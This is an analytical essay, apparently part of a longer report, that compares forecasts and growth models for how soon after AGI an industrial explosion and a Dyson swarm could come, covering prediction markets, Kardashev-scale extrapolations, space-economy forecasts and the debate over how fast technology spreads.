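In December 2024 the Metaculus forecast was 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%, from only 37 forecasters. It has since fallen by more than two-thirds, after nine more people made forecasts and some of the first 37 may have revised theirs.

Forecasters will also wait a long time to learn whether they were right. The question closes on 1 January 2036. If general AI arrives in November 2030, the five years end only weeks before that date, and forecasters give about even odds that it arrives later. Their scores also give them little reason to think hard about the difference between small probabilities. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who enters 0.3% instead of 3% gains about 0.03 points if no swarm is under construction and loses 2.3 if one is.

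The question's author, who then worked at Metaculus, gave a similar warning in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. The author asked forecasters to explain their reasoning in comments, because they have less of a track record on long-term questions, and advised readers to examine that reasoning before giving some of these predictions much weight. By November 2025 the Dyson swarm question had one comment and the energy question had none.

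A further problem is what forecasters mean by AGI. The site's best-known definition comes from its question on the first general AI system, whose criteria appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. (Manifold is a prediction market that mostly uses play money.) The AI has to pass four tests:

- hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
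- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%
- solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The model car is the only physical test, and one success is enough. A robot could pass it years before any robot can repair a smelter. If forecasters have this definition in mind, the five years include all the time needed to develop industrial robots, and a low forecast is weak evidence of how fast a robot economy would grow afterwards. One critic pointed out that the tasks are all short, so an AI could complete them and still be unable to replace most office workers.

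The forecast suggests that very fast expansion is a minority view even among people interested enough in AGI to forecast it. However, the forecast is too crude to distinguish someone who expects a swarm after 6 years from someone who expects one after 600.

### Christiano's probabilities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave much higher numbers in 2023. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him when an AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, and he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. These probabilities are for the capability, not for a completed sphere.

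He found the wording slightly odd, because the ability belongs to a civilisation with extensive physical infrastructure and not to an AI alone. He was also inconsistent about the size. He first said a Dyson sphere would provide about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is nearly half the Sun's output and 43 doublings from humanity's present energy use. A minute later he spoke of growing a billionfold from today, which is only 30 doublings.

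For 2030, Christiano reasoned that AI would have to be doing human jobs within three or four years, which would leave a couple of years to get from there to a Dyson sphere. He thought too many things could take longer than expected for the chance to be above 15%. When Patel remarked on how short that second period was, Christiano replied that his estimate was probably on the long end among the podcast's guests. He expected the period to last only weeks or months if measured from when AI could do all human cognitive work, because by then AI would already be speeding up progress enormously.

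Christiano called the numbers "pretty made up". They were six to nine months old, and the 40% figure probably dated from before the release of ChatGPT. During the interview he noticed that his guesses about the separate steps implied about 60% by 2040, and he didn't know which figure he would endorse after more thought. He gave no calculation for his estimate of a couple of years, so the interview shows what a well-informed person expected but adds no new evidence about doubling times.

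Two Manifold markets show how much a forecast depends on whether it concerns the ability to build a Dyson sphere or its actual construction. Christiano's numbers prompted the first, *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, which stood at 40% for 2040 in April 2025. The AI must be able to command enough productive capacity to build the sphere, and one trader reasonably asked how anyone would test that. The second, *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?*, listed a 4% chance that same month that a sphere would exist before 2040.

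The prices for later decades look careless. They rise by one percentage point between 2060 and 2090, then by eight points in the next 20 years, for no obvious reason. Manifold's *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* requires capturing only 1% of the Sun's output. In December 2025 its traders gave a 25% chance of success by the end of the century and 59% to "never". Neither market measures time from the arrival of AGI.

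### A thousandfold rise in energy use

A 2023 debate, *AI Timelines*, shows the disagreement more clearly because the participants forecast both an AI milestone and an industrial one. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023.

For remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They gave their energy forecasts as graphs, from which a reader estimated medians of 2031 for Kokotajlo and 2177 for Erdil. Subtracting the remote-jobs median from the energy median gives an interval of about 4 years for Kokotajlo and 114 for Erdil. Neither stated these intervals, and the difference between two medians is not quite a median interval, but that alone can't explain such a large gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

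A thousandfold rise in energy use takes ten doublings and would bring it to about 12% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is slightly above the 5% to 10% that Shulman thinks industry could use before waste heat becomes a serious problem, so the milestone falls at roughly the point where further growth would have to move into space. Kokotajlo's interval requires a doubling every five months with no start-up delay. Erdil's allows 11 years per doubling, still almost three times faster than the recent rate.

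Erdil distrusts arguments for extreme conclusions, especially this one, because he can imagine equally compelling stories for and against such growth. He gave a 50% chance that models like Davidson's, which predict AI progress from computing power, capture all or most of what matters. If they don't, he expects everything to take much longer. Kokotajlo thinks building models and arguing about them is a better way to judge whether a conclusion is true than considering how wild it seems.

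A reader asked Kokotajlo why four years would pass between the two milestones if AI would take off so quickly. Kokotajlo replied that the first milestone requires only that AI could do the jobs. He expected AI to become able to do nearly all physical work within the same year, perhaps the same month, but thought that replacing the workers would take longer. He later described a sequence in which AGI arrives in about 2027, superintelligence follows within a year, and a self-copying robot economy emerges within three years of that. Energy use would reach the thousandfold mark around then or soon after, depending on the doubling time.

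A commenter on *AI Timelines* objected that a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years had a probability below 0.1%. Humanity's energy use has risen only tenfold in the last 100 years, and the fastest doubling in the commenter's figures took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. Large power stations take five to ten years to build. At 1,000 times today's consumption, known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last less than three months. Supplying the energy from space would take about 20 million square kilometres of solar panels, enough to form a disc wider than the Moon.

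The point about fuel is right, so most of the energy would have to come from sunlight or fusion. The size of the array is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the panels were as light as Binder's plastic film, they would weigh about two billion tonnes, which a 100-tonne seed could reach in 24 doublings. That could take two years or several centuries, depending on the doubling time, and knowing the array's area doesn't help to estimate that.

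The historical record is the strongest part of the objection, but all of it comes from economies that needed human workers. One commenter replied similarly that a million superintelligences directing a whole country might design an economy that grows far faster. Another thought large-scale fusion or even Dyson spheres were plausible within five years of AGI if policy didn't hold growth back. Binder's model gives a middle figure of about 14 to 22 years from full automation for a thousandfold rise in total energy use, if that follows the model's path for electricity. This is much slower than Kokotajlo expects, but a probability below 0.1% would still be hard to defend unless full automation is decades away.

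### A Dyson sphere or a fivefold rise in GDP

Betting on explosive growth is awkward for people who expect it, so refusing such a bet is weak evidence of what someone believes. A reader offered Kokotajlo a €10,000 bet on energy use in 2027. Kokotajlo declined, partly because he expected almost all the growth to come after AGI, when money would be worth much less to him.

*Which occurs first* describes a bet between its author and Professor Gabe Weil on whether a Dyson sphere or a fivefold rise in real GDP would come first. Weil bet on GDP. If world GDP grew at 3.2% a year, the American economy's average rate since 1929, it would rise fivefold in about 51 years, by around 2076. The bet counts 17 exawatts of power use as a Dyson sphere. That is about a million times humanity's present use, or 20 doublings, but less than a twenty-millionth of the Sun's output. A full Dyson swarm would need another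 24 doublings.

The bet on the Dyson sphere looks almost impossible to win, because GDP needs fewer than two and a half doublings to rise fivefold. As one reader objected, building the sphere would seem to require an economy far more than five times larger. The only reason the bettor gives for taking that side is that people overestimate how hard the sphere is compared with the GDP growth.

There is a better argument for that side in how statisticians measure real GDP. They weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose the price of power halves whenever the quantity doubles, so that power keeps a constant share s of spending. If power use rises a millionfold and nothing else changes, real GDP is multiplied by

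1,000,000^s

GDP only doubles with a 5% share, but rises fivefold if the share is about 12%. The Dyson side could therefore win if power became extremely cheap and the rest of the economy hardly grew. It might also win if statisticians didn't count factories that AIs own and run in space.

Neither seems likely. An economy racing to build a Dyson sphere would probably spend much more than 12% of its income on power and the equipment to produce it, and robots that can build solar collectors can also build houses and cars. Even if GDP growth stayed at 3.2%, power use would have to double every 2.6 years for the next half-century to reach 17 exawatts first.

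Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a more informative wager between Matthew Barnett, who thinks AGI has a decent chance of greatly speeding up growth by 2043, and Ted Sanders, who thinks it has very little. Barnett's side wins if, by January 2043, world GDP or world energy use rises in a single year to at least 30% above its previous yearly peak, a rate that would double it every 2.6 years if sustained. Because either measure is enough, growth in energy use would still count if cheap power kept it from showing up in GDP. Growth this fast would appear in official statistics long before anyone had built a Dyson swarm.

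## Extrapolations from past growth and from today's space economy

Many published dates for a Dyson swarm come from extending a past growth rate until energy use matches the Sun's output, which puts the date centuries or millennia away. Consultants use a similar method over shorter periods to forecast the space industry's revenue. Most of these forecasts don't consider what would happen if machines could do nearly all human work. They are a baseline for a world without transformative AI, so they don't contradict a much shorter estimate that assumes it.

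### Dyson's 3,000 years

In *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation*, Dyson calculated that population and industry would grow a trillionfold in about 3,000 years at 1% a year. He wanted astronomers to look for the infrared glow of swarms of objects that aliens had built around their stars. He only had to show that a civilisation could build such a swarm in far less time than a star's lifetime, so an estimate of 300 or 30,000 years would have worked just as well. He said he was not arguing that this growth would happen in our solar system.

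Kardashev's 3,200-year estimate from 1964 used the same 1% rate. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, notes that Kardashev considered this rate conservative and that he calculated energy use would match the galaxy's output after 5,800 years. Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by energy use. Type I used about as much as humanity did in 1964, Type II used the whole output of its star, and Type III used the output of its galaxy.

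Later writers replaced the three types with a continuous scale, following a suggestion by the astronomer Carl Sagan:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Type 1 is now 10¹⁶ watts and Type 2 is 10²⁶, about a quarter of the Sun's output. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) puts the world's energy supply at 600 exajoules in 2025, or 1.9×10¹³ watts, which makes humanity about Type 0.73. Each tenth of a point on the scale is a tenfold increase in power, so Type 1 would take about 530 times as much energy as humanity uses now.

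Type 1 is close to the point where Shulman expects waste heat to limit industry on Earth. A civilisation could therefore reach Type 1 without any industry in space, but nearly all the growth from Type 1 to Type 2 would have to happen off Earth.

### How long at 1% a year?

The logarithm method that Nachtrieb and Smith used for the Sun's whole output also works for smaller increases in energy use. At 1% growth a year, energy use doubles in 70 years and rises tenfold in 231. Starting from the 2025 figure, humanity would reach Type 1 in about 2655 and match the Sun's output in about 5100. The table compares this with 2% growth and with the 44-doublings example, in which each doubling takes one year.

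| Rise in energy use from 2025 | 1% a year | 2% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 231 years | 116 years | 3.3 years |
| To Type 1 | 630 years | 316 years | 9 years |
| To the Sun's whole output | 3,080 years | 1,550 years | 44 years |

### Later dates on Kardashev's scale

In *Avoiding the Great Filter*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022) give 2371 as their best estimate for reaching Type 1. The team considers that date optimistic but achievable, according to the space blog Centauri Dreams. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) get a date of about 2500 by continuing the growth rate since 1975. They call projections to Type 2 more speculative.

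Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, are more pessimistic. They trained a machine-learning model on the energy use, income, population and climate of 66 countries, and it predicts that humanity will reach only Type 0.7474 by 2060. They think Type 1 may take millennia if energy technology stays on its present course. In a separate scenario where fusion power arrives around 2060 and has as much effect as the last industrial revolution, humanity uses about 50% more energy in 2100 than it otherwise would.

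The main model is a random forest, which makes predictions by averaging cases from its training data. It can't predict that any country will use more energy than the largest user in that data, so it could not have forecast an industrial explosion.

Dates for Type 2 are even less reliable. *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) gives a range of 3200 to 3500 in its abstract and 2800 to 3200 in its conclusion. Its date for Type 1, 2271, has a more serious inconsistency. With nuclear power growing 1.57% a year, the paper's simulation reaches 2×10¹⁷ watts in 2271 but doesn't reach 10¹⁶ watts, a twentieth as much, until 2636. A growing energy supply has to pass the lower figure first, so at least one of these dates must be wrong.

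Gurovich fitted two curves to world energy use from 1965 to 2024. One grows 2.01% a year and reaches the Sun's output in about 3547. The other is a straight line that adds 0.24 terawatts a year and takes 1.6 million billion years to reach that output, over 100,000 times the age of the universe. Both fit the data equally well. Gurovich points out that the date from any exponential curve follows from the assumed growth rate, so it isn't a testable prediction.

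Gurovich then argues that humanity will probably never reach Type 2, because linear growth is far too slow and exponential growth would overheat the planet within about 1,000 years. The overheating argument applies only to energy used on Earth, and he accepts that expansion into space or a new technological transition could allow exponential growth to continue.

### Why growth rates from the past can mislead

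Humanity used about 0.64 terawatts of power in 1800 and 1.4 in 1900. Extending that growth for another century gives about 3 terawatts in 2000, but the actual figure was about 13. Extrapolation can also overestimate growth. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) cites a 1975 prediction that humanity would need to build a Dyson-type structure by 2400 if energy use grew 7% a year. Fifty years of growth at that rate would have multiplied energy use about 30-fold, but it has less than tripled since 1975.

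Full automation could change the growth rate far more than electricity and oil did in the twentieth century. If total energy use grew as electricity does in Binder's model, humanity would reach Type 1 about 13 to 20 years after AI and robots could do every job. The extrapolations above reach the same level in 245 years to millennia because they use growth rates from economies that needed human workers.

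### What the space economy consists of

The consultancy Novaspace estimates that the space economy was worth $626 billion in 2025, according to New Space Economy's *A Skeptical Analysis of the Space Economy Outlook 2026*. Novaspace counts only $236 billion of this as the space market. The rest comes from services that depend on satellites, and such broad definitions can include the value a haulage company gets from tracking its lorries by GPS. New Space Economy estimates that hardware in space earned only $140 billion to $170 billion.

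The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon* gives a total of $686 billion without naming a source. Commercial activity accounts for $544 billion of that, which leaves about $142 billion for governments.

Satellite internet has been the main commercial success, and SpaceX's Starlink service earned $11.4 billion in 2025. Mining and manufacturing in space earn almost nothing. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, the two best-known asteroid-mining companies, both abandoned their original plans without selling any asteroid material. Varda has flown small manufacturing capsules, but manufacturing in space still has no large, regular source of revenue. Solar power from space is still limited to studies and demonstrations.

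These definitions matter for MacAskill's proposal to apply new restrictions once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. World output is roughly $117 trillion a year, so Novaspace's broad figure is already more than half of that threshold. The restrictions could take effect before anyone had built a factory in space, unless the rule counted only what machines produce off Earth.

### Forecasts for 2030 to 2040

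New Space Economy compares forecasts from Novaspace, the consultancy McKinsey with the World Economic Forum, and two banks, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America.

| Forecaster | Published | Target year | Size of the space economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2020 | 2030 | $1.4 trillion |
| Novaspace, broad definition | 2026 | 2034 | $1.01 trillion |
| Novaspace, space market only | 2026 | 2034 | $323 billion |
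| McKinsey and World Economic Forum | 2024 | 2035 | $1.8 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2017 | 2040 | $1.1 trillion |

About half the total in McKinsey's forecast, the highest for the 2030s, comes from businesses on Earth that use satellite data or signals. Novaspace defines the space market more narrowly and expects it to grow by $87 billion between 2025 and 2034. Even if all of that growth came from mining and manufacturing in space, it would be less than 0.1% of present world output. Novaspace's forecast implies growth of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the space market would take 180 years to reach the size of today's world economy.

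Bank of America's forecast of $1.4 trillion in 2030 already looks too high. If the space economy had grown at a steady percentage rate from $423 billion in 2020 to that level, it would have reached about $770 billion in 2025, 23% more than Novaspace's estimate. Some of this gap may come from different definitions of the space economy.

Revenue is also a poor measure of progress towards self-sustaining industry. A 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon that doubled every year might sell nothing for a decade, because it would use all its output to build more of itself. Another satellite internet service could add billions of dollars in revenue without making anything in space.

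### Mining more in space than on Earth

Economists at the Colorado School of Mines have projected that mining in space could overtake mining on Earth within decades. The growth this would require depends on the metal. Mines on Earth produce less than 200 tonnes of platinum a year, which a space mine starting at one tonne a year could match in fewer than eight doublings. Matching the more than 3 million tonnes of nickel mined on Earth each year would take about 22 doublings. To do that in 40 years, output would have to double every 22 months, slightly faster than the two-year doubling time of NASA's lunar factory without cooperation.

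Nobody is close to the starting point of one tonne. The largest sample any mission has brought back from an asteroid, collected by NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, weighs about 120 grams. Overtaking mines on Earth would also be a limited milestone for space industry if asteroid miners shipped the metal back to factories on Earth.

Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, makes a different argument in *Expanding economic activity in space may offer a solution to secular stagnation* (2023), an article he calls speculative. Secular stagnation is a long period of slow growth in which people save more, companies invest less, and interest rates can't fall far enough to correct the problem. Weinzierl thinks investment in space could raise demand, and that a new frontier could encourage innovation and population growth. If American public spending on space returned to its historical peak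 as a share of the budget or the economy, spending would rise by $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion over two decades, or $75 billion to $150 billion a year. The annual increase would be three to six times NASA's present budget.

He gives no date for large-scale space industry. His argument reverses the order found in most writing on AI and space, in which automation causes rapid growth on Earth and that growth then pays for expansion into space.

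His figures also weaken Dyson's reason for expecting a swarm. Dyson thought population pressure would eventually drive a species to use all its star's light, but the average fertility rate in rich countries fell from 2.84 children per woman in 1970 to 1.59 in 2020. If machines can build more machines, growth no longer depends on people having children, but it still requires demand for that many machines.

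### O'Neill's timetable

The physicist Gerard O'Neill published a much faster timetable in *Physics Today* in 1974. He gave 1988 as the earliest date for a space habitat with 10,000 residents and 2008 for one that might house millions. Most of the building material would come from the Moon. He later proposed that the residents earn their living by building satellites that send solar power to Earth. As of 2026, there are usually about ten people in orbit, and nobody has built a factory on the Moon.

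Launch costs were one reason. O'Neill counted on cheap flights by the Space Shuttle and rockets derived from it. NASA planned about 50 Shuttle flights a year but never flew more than nine, and each cost far more than promised. SpaceX has since cut launch costs to about a tenth of the Shuttle's, according to Weinzierl, and it did so with human engineers. Advanced AI could lower them further by automating rocket production, but a launch would still need fuel, a launch site and permission to fly.

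Lack of demand was a bigger problem. Solar power satellites seemed attractive after the 1973 oil crisis, but oil prices fell in the 1980s and no government or company ordered one. AI would not automatically create customers for power from space. It might create demand for computing in orbit or start a race between countries to claim resources, but both would compete with cheaper opportunities on Earth as long as Earth had room.

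AI would help most with labour. O'Neill's plan required thousands of workers in space, who needed air, food, gravity and thick shielding against radiation. Of these, robots need only some protection from radiation, so using them would make the first shipment far smaller and remove the need to build a habitat before a factory.

Nobody funded O'Neill's programme, so the missed dates in his construction schedule are weak evidence about how fast a lunar industry could grow once started. They are better evidence that a project can wait decades after its designers think it is ready to begin. Any such wait after AGI would add to the start-up delay.

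## Historical evidence that new technology spreads slowly

No one ever paid to build O'Neill's space habitats, but even inventions that people do buy have often spread slowly. Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly too, however capable it becomes. If they are right, AI would take decades to change heavy industry on Earth, and large-scale industry in space would probably come even later.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026, first published in April 2025), makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. It separates the invention of new AI methods from three later steps: turning them into products, getting people and companies to use the products, and reorganising work and institutions around them. Better AI could greatly speed up invention, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect the later steps to continue at the speed of people and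 organisations.

Rapid progress in AI therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither this disappointment nor a future breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. Data on how people and companies use AI are a better test of it.

### Forty years of electric factories

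Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and for nearly 40 years electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Kapoor and Narayanan take this example from the economic historian Paul David. Factory owners gained little from electrification at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. Owners could only learn how to do this by experimenting.

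The danger of mistakes on the road also slowed self-driving cars, because developers could expand their tests only gradually. The cars improve through a loop in which better software can drive in harder conditions and collect better data, and this process has taken more than two decades. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through a similar loop by playing against itself, and it became better at chess than any human within hours.

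| Technology | Starting point | What had happened later | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | First central power station, 1882 | Clear gains in productivity, about 1920 | Nearly 40 |
| Computing | Best computers of the early 1970s | Desktop computers about 100 million times as powerful, with US growth still about 2% a year | About 50 |
| Personal computers | First mass-market model, 1981 | 20% of American adults used one | 3 |
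| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 40% of American adults used it, August 2024 | Under 2 |

People can start using a technology within a few years and still wait decades for most of its economic benefit.

The slow electrification of factories is only a partial precedent for lunar industry. Much of the delay came from existing buildings and habits, and the Moon has no old factories to convert. AIs could also compare thousands of layouts in simulation before robots built one. But nobody has ever run a smelter on the Moon, so lunar builders would lack the working examples that factory owners had in 1900.

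*AGI is not a milestone*, by the same two researchers, notes that economic growth averaged less than 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution. They think AGI might eventually raise growth to 10% a year, but say it is far from clear how. If energy use grew by 10% a year, the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's whole output would take about 320 years.

### The slowest input

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises how the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the idea of weak links to explain why vastly better computers did not speed up economic growth. Economists call an input a weak link if its failure makes the rest of the product worth little. One example is the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

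Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*, a debate from 2023, discuss a simple model of this. The economist Matt Clancy supposes that technological progress requires many tasks and that nobody can skip any of them. If machines instantly do half the tasks, the others take as long as before, so progress doesn't speed up. But if the displaced workers retrain, each remaining task has twice as many people and takes half the time. The most that automation can multiply output is therefore

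maximum gain = 1 / share of tasks that people still do

Automating half the tasks can double output, automating 75% can quadruple it, and automating 95% can raise it 20-fold. Clancy also uses the model to explain why growth stayed steady through a century of automation. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year while new inventions become 1% harder to find, the two effects cancel out.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a more detailed model from American data. It attributes about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In the model, even an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy.

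Some forecasts of AI's economic effects are correspondingly slow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites results in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario from those results, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, based on an expectation of earlier automation. If energy use grew steadily, 44 doublings would take about 250 years at 13% a year and 116 years at 30%.

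These models allow very fast growth once machines can do everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Much of his disagreement with Binder is therefore about how long full automation will take, which affects the start-up delay.

### One task in 20

Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach a more optimistic conclusion. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. A 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, so the engineers would have a little over four years if machines double annually, or about two months if they double every two weeks.

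The 20-fold figure holds only if every displaced worker can learn the remaining work. If only a tenth of them could, production would grow less than threefold before there were too few workers to do that work. The share could easily be that low if the remaining work were something like repairing chip-making machines.

A 20-fold increase is also far less than the growth needed in space. Today's roughly 3.5 billion workers, at 2,000 hours each, would supply 7 trillion hours of labor a year. In an economy 20 trillion times the present size, that would be only about 20 minutes a year for each part as large as today's world economy. In practice, a Dyson swarm would therefore need complete automation, though an early lunar industry might not.

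If people still did a quarter of the tasks, Clancy's rule would allow only a fourfold rise in output. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, argues that output could rise 10- to 100-fold, because large numbers of AI workers could partly make up for the shortage of human ones. His assumption seems reasonable for research, where more analysis can replace some experiments, but not for manufacturing, where no number of designers can replace a missing part such as a bearing.

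Besiroglu and Clancy also estimated the probability that growth would be at least ten times its past rate for a decade if AI automated the vast majority of tasks. Besiroglu said 65%, and Clancy said 10% to 20%.

Besiroglu and Ege Erdil later founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they compare the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Farming, transport, law, finance and cities had to change along with engines, and they expect AI to need similar changes across the economy.

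They don't expect AI to be able to do every remote job until around 2045, but they expect the economy to eventually double every year or two, so most of their caution is about when AGI arrives. If energy use doubled that fast, a thousandfold rise would take 10 to 20 years, much less than the 114 years between Erdil's two median forecasts from 2023. He may have changed his mind or may expect a long wait before the fast growth begins.

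### How quickly AI and robots are spreading

Binder argues that new technologies now spread faster than they used to, and that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the figures from the 2024 survey but doubt the comparison, because a personal computer was expensive and anyone could try a chatbot for free. Most people in the survey used AI only occasionally, for a total of 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology added that less than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release.

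More recent figures support Binder. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI by May 2026. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* finds that the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of users in the year to June 2025, so the average user was sending more messages. But chatbot adoption is weak evidence about how quickly AI will change heavy industry, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot without building anything.

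Robots are better evidence, and they have spread more slowly. The world's stock most recently took six years to double. But Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15% to 20%. If costs kept falling by 40% a year, a $100,000 robot would cost about $8,000 after five years. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so reliability may soon be a bigger obstacle than price.

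Binder expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains. This is plausible for office work, since an AI that can use ordinary software and email would need few changes to the workplace. Robots are more like cars, because companies have to manufacture and maintain them.

He also calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a forecast of the calendar date, but the time from AGI to space industry doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Diffusion could take up most of that time if the number of machines doubles quickly.

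### Does competition prevent delay?

Binder argues that competition would defeat most attempts to hold growth back. This is a good reply to the idea that governments would choose slow growth, but it is weaker against delays that nobody chooses. Factory owners in 1900 competed hard with each other and still took decades to learn how to use electricity well. Competition can lead firms to fund more experiments at once, but it does little to shorten each one.

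Governments have also sometimes restrained a technology despite strong reasons to acquire it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has required inspections, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force. These efforts partly succeeded because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable bottleneck. Space industry might have one, because it needs large rockets and launch sites that are hard to hide, so governments could probably restrain it more easily than software.

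### A one-time delay and a persistent bottleneck

Binder says that diffusion can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. Whether the delay matters much depends on whether it happens once or slows every doubling. If growth needs several inputs and none can replace another, the total time is roughly

T = one-time delay + number of doublings × doubling time of the slowest input

The table compares a 40-year delay, about as long as factories took to benefit from electricity, with an essential input that can double only every three years. Both numbers are illustrative.

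| Obstacle | 10 doublings, machines double yearly | 44 doublings, machines double yearly | 10 doublings, machines double every two weeks | 44 doublings, machines double every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 44 years | 5 months | 1.7 years |
| One-time delay of 40 years | 50 years | 84 years | 40 years | 42 years |
| Input that doubles every three years | 30 years | 132 years | 30 years | 132 years |
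| Both | 70 years | 172 years | 70 years | 172 years |

If machines could otherwise double every year, the slow input adds two years to each doubling. This adds up to more than the 40-year delay only after 20 doublings. Faster machines don't speed up growth while the slow input lasts, so the last two columns match the first two in the bottom rows.

A bottleneck that engineers eventually remove has much the same effect as a one-time delay. If the slow input held back only the first four doublings, it would add eight years in the yearly case. Besiroglu expects most bottlenecks to end this way and a sudden spurt to follow, as the economy uses the productivity they had suppressed. In heavy industry the spurt would probably be smaller, because few companies would build factories they couldn't yet use.

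### Applying the argument to space

None of these writers estimates how long slow diffusion would delay space industry. Kapoor and Narayanan decline to look that far ahead, and compare doing so to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI asks how long a Dyson swarm would take after AI research is automated, but only suggests a method for researching the question. Extending the argument to space would require working out which steps would cause a one-time delay and which would slow every doubling.

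Experiments and hardware tests would mostly cause a one-time delay. Lunar robots don't endanger pedestrians as self-driving cars do, so engineers could let many prototypes fail at once. But they can't test an improved design until they know why the last one failed. Three successive designs for the asteroid belt, each tested for a year after a 15-month trip to Ceres, would take almost seven years. Testing would become a persistent bottleneck only if each larger stage of the industry needed new designs that also took years to prove.

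Construction delays could recur with every new factory. Potter (2026) notes in *Construction Costs Rarely Fall* that construction productivity has stagnated or fallen in the United States and most other large, wealthy countries. Those records come from human builders, so robots may do better. But if every new machine had to wait a year for a building, a one-year doubling time would rise to about 19 months, and a two-week doubling time to about four months. 44 doublings would then take 69 years in the first case and 14 years in the second. This calculation uses the same equation as the one for the shipping delay to Ceres.

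Launch sites would be a persistent bottleneck only while the space industry depended on imports from Earth. During that period, permits could limit launches. Rockets share the sky with aircraft, and *AI as Normal Technology* cites air traffic control as an example of an institution stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology.

Imported chips could also become scarce on Earth. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* had thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, but doubted it would prevent fairly fast growth.

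Finance is harder to predict. Suppose that factories on Earth can double every year, while a space programme needs five years of development before it starts to grow. An investor who chooses space would give up a 32-fold increase in factories on Earth over those five years. Private investors might therefore wait until growth on Earth slows, though a government that wanted to claim territory could pay much earlier. The need for finance would mainly delay the start, because a self-sufficient industry could build its own machines once it was running.

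If the industry had to sell what it made, demand could slow its growth. If demand doubled every five years, for example, output would eventually double no faster than that, however quickly the machines could copy themselves. This limit would not apply if the owner wanted the machines for its own use, as a government in an arms race might.

### What evidence would help

The first few doublings after robots became capable would be more informative than the date when growth began. If the main problem were a one-time delay, output might barely change for years and then double quickly several times. If it were a persistent bottleneck, robots might spread quickly at first, but electricity, chips or some other essential input would keep doubling at the same slow rate.

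Early growth could look slow in both cases. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but disputes that this would make AI like earlier technologies. Even in Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling of electricity output takes twice as long as the second. A slow first doubling would therefore be weak evidence of a persistent bottleneck, while three or four slow doublings would be much stronger evidence.

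Prices would also help distinguish temporary shortages from persistent ones. A scarce input should become expensive, which would encourage companies to make more of it or find a substitute. If its price then fell as production expanded, the shortage was probably temporary. If the price stayed high after years of heavy investment, something more persistent was probably limiting production.

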